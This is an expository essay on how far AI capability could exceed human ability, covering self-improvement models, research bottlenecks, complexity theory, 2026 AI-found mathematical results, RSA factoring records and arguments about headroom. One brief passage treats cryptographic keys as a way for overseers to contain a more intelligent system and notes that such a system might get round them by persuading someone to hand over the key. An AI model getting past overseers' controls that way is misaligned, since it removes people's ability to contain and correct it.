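A minimum time per step also limits how explosive self-improvement can be. Many models use the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is an AI system's capability and t is time. When r is greater than 1, capability would grow without limit as a finite date approached. Ord objects that the equation assumes continuous improvement, whereas real AI systems improve in steps, with each system helping to build a better one. He calls the time each step takes the generation time.

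With steps, capability can reach a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. If the cycles take T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

1. The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. The gains from all the cycles add up to more than any finite amount.

The sum of the generation times is finite only if they approach zero fast enough. If cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and keep halving, they add up to two years, so there is an asymptote even if every cycle adds the same small amount. If they instead take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however much each cycle adds.

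Ord illustrates this with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and therefore also double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take almost four years, and each later one takes a month. Speed then never becomes infinite, but it still grows 4,096-fold in the year after the fifth doubling.

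Ord thinks the generation time probably has a floor. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but improving how developers train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fast cycles cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slow ones advance too. He also warns that growth without an asymptote can still be dangerous, because if AI made research only ten times as fast, companies would get a decade of progress every year.

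### Has AI research sped up?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

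These results are consistent with a bottleneck. If writing code had taken 30% of the time in a research project, doing it instantly would make the project only 1.4 times as fast. AI could still have helped even if the trend stayed steady, since progress might otherwise have slowed as good ideas became harder to find. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, told an interviewer at the end of November that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains. This was his judgement rather than a measurement, and it is in some tension with the October report.

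Epoch AI's October test suggests that a lack of good ideas, as well as of experiments, slows progress. The AI systems in the test fell far short of a recent human training method, so a much better idea existed and they did not find it. The same lack of ideas may explain why METR found no clear acceleration across seven algorithmic problems by August.

None of this evidence can settle the dispute over ρ. The ceiling in the production function applies when research labour is so plentiful that adding more hardly helps, but capable research labour was still scarce in 2026 because AI systems needed people to choose directions and correct mistakes. If AI takes over most of that work and progress stays at its present pace, the case for a strong bottleneck will be much better.

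### Drug trials

Medicine has a clear example of a slow test. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug it found with the help of AI to treat lung scarring. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well. That wait would have been the same even if the company had found the drug instantly.

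Amodei thinks much of the delay comes from the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large trials to find out whether it is worth taking. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that worked twice as well would need about a quarter as many. Someone who designs a better drug can therefore make its trial smaller, which no agent in Luuk's simulation can do.

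Approval can be quick when a treatment works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei argues that about two would have been enough. COVID-19 was a favourable case because the virus spread so fast that researchers could soon see which volunteers the vaccine had protected. A trial of a drug for a slow disease must last long enough for the disease to progress, however well the drug works.

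Ageing is the extreme case, because a trial that measured how long people lived would take decades. Amodei suggests looking for biomarkers, measurements of the body that reliably track ageing and would soon show whether a drug was working. An AI system might quickly find a promising one by comparing old blood samples with records of how long the donors lived. But this would only show that the measurement predicts lifespan in people who never took the drug. Finding out whether a drug that changes the measurement also lengthens life would probably still require a long trial, at least the first time.

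## Computational complexity and what has been proved hard

A reasoner that has all the data it needs and no experiment to wait for still has to work out the answer. Complexity theory studies how many steps that takes. For some problems, the number of steps seems to grow so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases. An AI system is a program running on a computer, so this limit would apply to it however intelligent it was.

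### Running time, P and NP

Theorists usually measure an algorithm by its worst-case running time, the number of steps it takes on the hardest input of size n. They treat an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that this number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, extra information that lets a computer check the answer in polynomial time.

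In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But even among a million users there are about 10¹¹⁸⁵ possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a way to find the right one that is much faster than trying them all.

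The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause has a form like "A or B or not C". 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Tens of thousands of other problems, including colouring maps and planning delivery routes, are also NP-complete. Most theorists believe that none of them has a polynomial-time algorithm (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

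If they are right, no reasoner can quickly solve every large instance of these problems, and planning, scheduling and design are full of them.

### Ten more variables

Trying every setting of n binary variables takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Adding ten variables multiplies the work by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more in the same time. A computer a million times as fast can handle about twenty more.

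A better algorithm can help much more. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that solves 3-SAT in about 1.618ⁿ steps, multiplied by the length of the formula. The table leaves out that multiplier and shows roughly how large a problem can be solved in a given number of steps.

| Steps needed | Largest n with 10¹⁸ steps | Largest n with 10²¹ steps |
|---|---|---|
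| 2ⁿ | 60 | 70 |
| 1.618ⁿ | 86 | 100 |
| n³ | 1 million | 10 million |
| n² | 1 billion | 32 billion |

With 10¹⁸ steps, the 1985 algorithm can handle 26 more variables than exhaustive search. Exhaustive search would need a computer 77 million times as fast to match it. How much a more intelligent system could gain on such problems therefore depends mainly on whether better algorithms exist for it to find.

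### Felten's argument from chess

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue that self-improving machines may run into the same kind of limit. A chess program searches a tree of moves and replies that grows exponentially with depth, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work. In a post for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Felten points out that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially.

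Felten then considers the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a machine cleverer than people could design better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence produced only linear gains in its skill as a designer. Intelligence, I, would then grow at a rate proportional to log(I). A machine a million times as intelligent as the starting point would improve only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent. After time T, intelligence would have grown roughly as T × log(T), which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

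This is a good reply to the word "unquestionably", and Felten needs it to do no more than that. He finds it very plausible that machine design has such diminishing returns, but accepts that nobody can be sure. Chess is weak evidence for this because the returns diminish only on some scales of playing strength. The same progress is exponential when measured as odds of winning, and chess gives no way to tell which measure is more like skill at designing machines. The argument also compares different inputs, since chess programs improved through computing power and better algorithms, while the input to machine design is intelligence itself, and the returns to each can differ. Complexity theory has no theorem about how hard it is to design a better AI system.

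### Limits with a proof

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program H existed. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no program can solve it in every case.

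The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, uses the same trick with a time limit. D now runs each program on that program's own text for a limited number of steps and gives the opposite answer if the program finishes. Any program that always finishes well within that limit must give a different answer from D on at least one input. So some problems can be solved in about 2ⁿ steps but not in polynomial time. Chess on an n × n board is a natural example. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that working out who wins from a given position takes exponential time as the board grows.

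These theorems apply to every possible program, so no superintelligence could get around them. But they concern infinite families of inputs. The result about n × n chess does not determine how many steps perfect play needs on the ordinary 8 × 8 board, and Turing's result does not prevent a program from being right about almost all the software people write.

Most problems that people cite as hard have no such proof. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow explained that theorists lacked the tools to prove strong limits and relied instead on assumptions such as P ≠ NP. He thought some of the other assumptions were too strong to be completely sure of, but he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon, an expectation that held for ten years before it failed.

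### How the conjectured limits fared in 2026

AI systems settled many of these questions in about two months. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on October 6, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later released more.

| Question | What many researchers expected | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does 3-SAT take exponential time? | Yes (the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH) | No |
| Can a computer find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero in much less than n² steps? (3SUM) | No | Yes, in about n^1.9992 |
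| Can it find all shortest routes in a network of n points in much less than n³ steps? | No | Yes, for whole-number distances, in about n^2.9995 |
| What is the exponent of matrix multiplication? | 2 | Exactly 9/4 |
| Are many problems hard even to approximate well? (the Unique Games Conjecture) | Opinions differed | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
| Is VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP? | Yes | Yes |
| Is P ≠ NP? | Yes | Still open |

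The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), proposed by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, was the most influential of the assumptions to be refuted. If it were true, every algorithm for 3-SAT would need at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so researchers could reduce c but the running time would still grow exponentially. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic released its own. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had found a more elementary, 18-page proof with extensive help from ChatGPT, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

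According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power O(n × log log n / √log n) steps, multiplied by a polynomial, where n is the number of variables and the O hides a constant factor. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, log log n / √log n is about 1.05 for a thousand variables and 0.97 for a million. It falls to 0.08 only at 10^10000 variables.

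The algorithm is useless in practice. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its version beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

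The new method does not speed up every problem in NP. Translating a delivery-route problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, so the best known algorithm for the delivery problem still takes about 2ⁿ steps. The gain also disappears when translating Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. According to Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math*, OpenAI separately improved the running time for Subset Sum from about 2^(0.5n) to 2^(0.49n). For a list of 100 numbers, that would halve the work at best.

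Anthropic's improvements for 3SUM and shortest routes are just as slight. If constant factors are ignored, lowering the exponent of 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Gasarch says that three of his favourite hardness assumptions suffered setbacks within a month. He suggests replacing them with weaker conjectures, such as that 3SUM takes at least about n^1.5 steps, though he jokes that an AI will then find an algorithm with the exponent 1.499999.

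Knowledge of matrix multiplication changed more, with both a faster method and a proved limit on speed. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's October method lowered it to 9/4 by a completely different route. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. For n = 10,000, again ignoring constant factors, the school method needs 10¹² steps, the previous record about 3 × 10⁹ and the new method 10⁹. Many researchers had hoped for an exponent of 2, which would have meant 10⁸ steps, but the proof rules that out for every future reasoner as well.

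Another November result concerned linear programming, the task of finding the best plan when the goal and the constraints are simple sums, such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make. Polynomial-time algorithms already existed, but the number of arithmetic steps they needed depended on how many digits the numbers had. OpenAI's algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the number of digits. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

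### Will anyone prove that P ≠ NP?

Fortnow does not expect to see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by people or machines. A proof would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including every neural network, and he compares using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together on a trip to the moon. A reader of his post objected that AI may soon do hundreds of years' worth of mathematics in months. The reader added that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, must once have looked just as hopeless because a proof had to rule out every other arrangement.

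Scott Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. He changed his mind after the proof that matrix multiplication needs an exponent above 2 (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). He had never expected this to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, since both proofs have to rule out every possible method. He was surprised again that week when Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Theorists had treated that problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

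The new proofs weaken Fortnow's argument, but they cover only calculations built from additions and multiplications, which are easier to analyse than arbitrary programs. The bounds are also far below what theorists believe is true. VP ≠ VNP concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n table of numbers. Anthropic proved that the size of any circuit that computes it must grow at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. For n = 1,024, with logarithms and powers to base 2 and c set to 1, that is about 3 million operations, while the best known method takes around 2¹⁰²⁴.

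Both men believe that P ≠ NP, so a proof would confirm what most people in the field already assume. The failures of 2026 are only a mild reason to doubt it. Researchers had believed the 3SUM conjecture largely because many people had looked for a faster algorithm and not found one, and AI systems have now shown that this kind of evidence is unreliable. Gasarch is more convinced by another argument for P ≠ NP, which is that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would make every problem in NP easy. He had wanted a similar argument for the 3SUM conjecture but never had one.

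### The RSA records

Factoring shows that a hard problem can become a little easier in practice while the theory stays the same. RSA encryption uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and most theorists doubt that it is NP-complete.

From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number anyone had factored was 829 bits long. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), by PostQuantum.com, reports that the record was broken twice that month. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the coding agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used machines that were otherwise idle.

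The number field sieve is the standard algorithm for factoring large numbers. The work it takes to factor a number N grows roughly as exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)). This is slower than exponential growth in the number of digits, but much faster than any polynomial.

| Length of the number | Approximate work, compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|
| 862 bits | 2.6 times |
| 896 bits | 7 times |
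| 1,024 bits | 200 times |
| 2,048 bits | 230 billion times |

By this estimate, the two records together represent about a sevenfold increase in work, which better engineering and spare hardware could supply without new mathematics. Weis said that many organisations with large collections of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. The 2,048-bit keys in common use today are about a billion times harder to break than those, a gap too large for careful programming to close.

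A better algorithm might make factoring practical. Aaronson wrote in November that he was almost certain, based on several sources, that AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography, but he was much less sure what they were. Treating factoring as a firm limit on AI means relying on a conjecture, and conjectures of this kind did badly in 2026.

### Typical cases and good enough answers

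The main reply to the argument from complexity is that agents rarely need an exact answer in the worst case. In linear programming, the classic example, companies have relied for decades on the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of possible plans. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which it visits all 2ⁿ corners. Problems from real factories almost never look like this, and the method usually finishes quickly.

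The same is true of 3-SAT and its relatives. Modern solvers set one variable, work out what that forces, and continue until they reach a contradiction. They then add a clause that rules out the combination responsible, and backtrack. These solvers routinely handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables when checking chip designs, because those formulas have a structure that the learned clauses exploit. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm that refuted ETH will never beat these solvers in practice, even though their worst-case running time is much longer.

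Mathematics may be the most striking case of AI succeeding at a problem that is hard in the worst case. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one. Finding short proofs is as hard in the worst case as 3-SAT, but AI systems found hundreds of important ones in the autumn of 2026. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that the field was a long way from an AI that could fill in the details of his informal proofs. He admits he did not imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself less than five years later.

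In 2006, a team including David Applegate found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although 2ⁿ has almost 26,000 digits when n is 85,900. Many problems also become easier when an approximate answer is enough. A delivery company, for example, would do nearly as well with a route 1% longer than the shortest one.

Approximation also has limits, and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture made them firmer. Suppose we want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more on every network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Aaronson notes that the same applies to a range of other optimisation problems. But this limit, too, is on guarantees for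 the worst network, and an agent can often do better on ordinary networks.

An agent can also choose which problems to solve. To be sure that a program will stop, engineers write it with loops that run a fixed number of times, instead of trying to solve the halting problem for all programs. A firm that can't find the best delivery timetable can buy another lorry. This freedom is easy to overlook because complexity theory takes the problem as given.

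### Where hard problems still bind

In cryptography, an opponent does set the problem. Cryptographers choose keys to make a typical case as hard as they can, so an attacker has no easy cases to pick from and can't use an answer that is 99% right. Fortnow asks what people could do if P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means. The challenge is fair, but he exaggerates a little. A month later he wrote that P = NP would speed up the search for cures for diseases, so he evidently thinks hard problems still slow some useful work.

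Complexity theory thus rules out some feats. If P ≠ NP, no system will solve every large scheduling problem exactly in a reasonable time, and extra hardware will do little for any system that has to fall back on exhaustive search. No system will multiply large matrices in fewer than about n^2.25 steps. These results don't place a limit near human ability, because they also apply to people, who are far slower at all of these tasks. How far the limits lie above human performance depends on how much structure real problems have, and experts can badly misjudge it, as events in the autumn of 2026 showed.

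Hard problems are also useful to an overseer. A long enough cryptographic key would keep a much more intelligent system out of a computer as well as it keeps out a person, provided that no fast algorithm exists for breaking it and the system can't get the key another way, such as by persuading someone to hand it over.

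## The case for large headroom above human ability

The limits on prediction, data, experiments and computation apply to every system, but they don't settle how far a system could surpass people. The case for large headroom begins with why human brains are no better than they are. Most of the reasons have little to do with whether more intelligence would be useful.

### Why evolution stopped where it did

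Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* lists several biological constraints on human intelligence. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, which limits the size of the brain. Brain cells use a lot of energy, which limits their number. Signals travel slowly along nerves, and as a brain gets bigger, wiring takes up a growing share of its volume.

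Computers face much looser versions of these constraints. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, while signals in an optical cable travel about two million times as fast. People also have only one lifetime to learn in, and each child has to start from the beginning.

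Evolution tends to enlarge a brain only while doing so helps reproduction more than it hurts it. Suppose a brain of size x brings a benefit of ln(x) and a burden of c × x. The best size is then 1/c, so if c were 1,000 times smaller, the best size would be 1,000 times larger. Evolution's stopping point therefore depends on the burden of each unit of brain and need not be near any ceiling. But the benefit in this example would rise by only ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units, and we can't infer from this argument how much a unit of benefit is worth.

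Evolution may have stopped increasing human intelligence before the returns fell sharply, although some people argue that it must have reached that point because intelligence made humans dominant. The individual bears the burden of a larger brain, while the whole group can copy the ideas it produces, so a person with a smaller brain can do well by living among clever people. Language is also probably too recent, on an evolutionary timescale, for brains to have adapted to it fully.

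Within the human range, higher ability continues to correlate with greater achievement. Sotala cites an American study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able people, most of them in the top 1%.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Gained tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1% | – | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
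| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

The most able children may also have had better schools and more encouragement, and tenure partly reflects success in competing for a fixed number of posts. Even so, it would be odd if the returns to ability kept rising this far up the human range and then stopped rising just above it.

### What computers add

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over brains. All of them grow as computers become faster or more plentiful.

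- A language model can take in several books in seconds. With suitable sensors and machines, an AI system could also observe and act much faster than a person.
- Faster chips speed up each step of thinking, and more chips allow more steps at once. A system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in about a week.
- An AI system can hold far more in working memory, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
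- An AI system can move to a better computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- Operators can copy a system exactly, including everything it has learned. They can also pause it, or restore it from a backup.
- Copies can share what they learn directly. If they have the same design, they can even pool the numerical adjustments that training makes to each one.

The last two matter most for organisations. A hospital that wants another surgeon has to wait for someone to complete years of training, but a company with one good AI engineer can have 10,000 copies as soon as it has the computers to run them.

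Copies help less than their number suggests if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right about 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time if they are copies that all fail on the same questions. Sharing experience also has a limit. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them, which is the problem with learning sales from recordings.

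Machines may also have some disadvantages compared with brains. Brains may be more energy-efficient because they don't compute digitally. Neil Lawrence thinks that people form deep, compact models of the world because they can exchange so little information with one another. A machine without that restriction might never need to form such models. Training on human text seems to give AI systems some of them, but nobody knows whether it gives them enough.

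### Ten times as much effective compute each year

How quickly these advantages grow depends partly on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result with a third of the calculations, effective compute triples on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three trends.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Evidence |
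|---|---|---|
| More calculations per dollar | 1.5 times | Six decades of better hardware |
| More spending on hardware | 2.5 times | Roughly the last decade |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 times | Roughly the last decade, with some estimates around 6 |

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If this tenfold yearly growth lasted ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, there would be enough compute to run more copies than there are people.

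They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors multiply. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow 22.5 times a year, and after ten years it would be over 3,000 times what their estimate of tenfold annual growth implies. Growth could also be much slower, especially if companies increase their spending more slowly. Genewein and colleagues call tenfold growth conservative because it is at the lower end of published estimates.

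Even without more spending, they expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This would make today's best AI work cheap even if models became no more capable. The savings would be smaller if most useful work came to need much larger models, which is likely in contests such as computer security, where both sides keep spending more.

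Effective compute is an input, so we can't infer how fast ability will grow from the growth in effective compute alone. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If every equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, ability rises by one step a year. If ability is proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think the relationship could be either of these or anything in between. They add that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, no matter how much computing power is available, so progress depends on finding better ways to search.

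### Expertise as simulation and pattern recognition

To work out what an AI system would do better, Sotala asks what human experts do. He draws on the psychologist Gary Klein and divides expertise into recognising patterns and running mental simulations.

Klein describes a firefighter whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than it should have been, and strangely quiet. The firefighter felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He had recognised that the scene did not match an ordinary kitchen fire. With more time, he might have simulated how the fire could have started and worked out where it was.

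Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. Computer models already handle thousands of variables. An AI system could also investigate many possible causes at once and combine the results, whereas a human forecaster who investigates one may lose track of the others.

A little more skill can extend forecasts a long way. In Tetlock's forecasting tournament, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. Sotala doubts that the superforecasters considered vastly more factors, so he thinks a simulation with moderately more factors might be much more useful. But the tournament compared only people, and a larger simulation also needs data on the extra factors.

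Sotala's discussion of pattern recognition starts from a view shared by Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that experts develop reliable intuition only where visible clues have a stable relationship with what happens next and where they get quick, clear feedback. Chess players and weather forecasters have both, but stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often don't.

Sotala adds that how predictable a field is depends on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, and researchers have used Facebook "likes" to build personality profiles slightly more accurate than those by people's own friends. More capable systems may find patterns in other fields that look random to us, though some data contain few patterns to find, as in the Fragile Families Challenge. Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence,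 but that he can't say by how much.

### Returns on reinvestment

In a 2013 paper that Sotala discusses, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what happens when a system uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He calls the result the return on cognitive reinvestment. If each unit of improvement lets the system find k more units, the total gain from one initial unit is 1 + k + k² + .... The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9, and it has no limit if k stays at 1 or above.

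Nobody can measure k directly, so Yudkowsky looks at human evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He argues that if a bigger brain were enough to make a human, evolution could have produced humans much sooner, because brain size responds quickly to selection. Better mental algorithms must therefore have been important too. The small difference in size also counts against the idea that every modest gain in ability requires an enormous increase in hardware.

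We can't infer the shape of the whole curve from one comparison, but even steeply diminishing returns could leave a lot of headroom. The fourfold difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans is two doublings. If every further doubling brought as much as each of those two, ten more would make a difference five times as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans. Ten doublings is about a thousandfold increase, and Genewein and colleagues expect effective compute to grow that much every three years. The argument's weak point is its assumption that brains explain the difference between the species, since culture may explain much of it.

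### The case that people are already near the limit

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring abilities, thinks there is little room above human intelligence. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes posts from March in which he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. On this view, increasing intelligence is like polishing a ball to make it rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that even clever individuals have not quite reached the bound. He also accepts that machines will have faster processing and better memory, but says people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

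Chollet is right that a bound exists. A reasoner cannot extract more information from data than the data contain, and in the earlier example of the biased coin, a child who counts heads already reaches that bound. The important question is how close people come to it on harder problems. If a scientist extracts 90% of the information in the data, a perfect reasoner can extract only 11% more than the scientist, but if the scientist extracts 1%, a perfect reasoner can extract a hundred times as much. His posts give no measurements that show which case is closer to the truth.

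Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, raised a similar possibility earlier. He observes that talking to Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao's advice on where to have lunch would probably be ordinary. Perhaps nobody could do much better at choosing a restaurant. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who argues that a better reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but can't produce new facts without contact with reality.

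Smith nevertheless expects machines to achieve far more than people, because they combine humanlike reasoning with the strengths of computers. He gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump taller than a millimetre. Making them takes countless small tricks spread among many employees, none of whom knows them all. An AI system with enough sensors could bring such knowledge together. Smith also suggests that some regularities are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but simple enough for a machine to use. His best example is human language, which language models write fluently although linguists never found a simple set of rules for it.

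This is a good reply to Chollet's point about tools, because a scientist can store a million observations in a database but can think about only a few at a time, and can pass on to colleagues only what fits into words or diagrams. Even if Chollet is right about intelligence as he defines it, there could still be large headroom above human ability. A system that learned no more from each example than a person does, but remembered everything and worked 50 times as fast, would get much better results.

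### Groups with tools as universal reasoners

Barak and Edelman draw a different argument from computer science. Once a computer can perform a few basic operations, it can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. After that, its limits depend on its total resources, not on how sophisticated its parts are. They argue that humans passed a similar threshold with language, and that individual intelligence no longer limits humanity because printing and the internet have since let people combine their efforts.

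They think Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more knowledge to build on, not because he was cleverer. They estimate that since the scientific revolution, economic output has grown 10,000-fold and the distances people can measure have grown a trillionfold, although human brains have barely changed. They also think the ability to pass on knowledge explains more of the gap between humans and chimpanzees than individual intelligence does.

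Universality concerns what a system can eventually calculate, regardless of how long it takes. If eight billion people each did one sum per second, they would take about a day and a half to match one second of work by a modern AI chip. Barak and Edelman would answer that people have AI chips too, which is why they compare AI with people who use AI. That comparison helps in judging who would win a contest, but much of the ability on the human side may lie in the machine.

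Their history also supports the case for headroom. If better organisation and tools achieved so much with the same brains, the people of 1500 were far below the limit, and we have no particular reason to think we are near it. AI systems that copy themselves and share experience would improve the collective resources that Barak and Edelman consider most important.

Whether returns to predictive skill diminish depends on how they are measured, as with Ord's example of reliability. A last argument for steeply diminishing returns, common in online discussions, is that each equal gain in predictive skill adds less accuracy than the one before. If each gain halves the errors, accuracy goes from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5% and 93.75%, rising half as much each time. But a reasoner that is right 99.9% of the time can follow a chain of reasoning about ten times as long as one that is right 99% of the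 time, with the same risk of a mistake.

### Games

Chess and Go provide the clearest measurements. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2882, while the best programs are rated around 3600 on separate lists for programs. The two scales don't match exactly, but a rating gap of 700 would mean that the human scores less than 2% of the available points in games against the program. Barak and Edelman accept that even a program running on an ordinary laptop is far too strong for any person.

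In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned the game without human examples and, after three days of practice, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, so a long history of serious effort by talented people is weak evidence that human skill in a field is near the limit of what is possible.

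A system that far exceeds human ability can still have weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by using a strategy that another program had discovered. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones, a danger an ordinary player would have noticed.

### Mathematics in 2026

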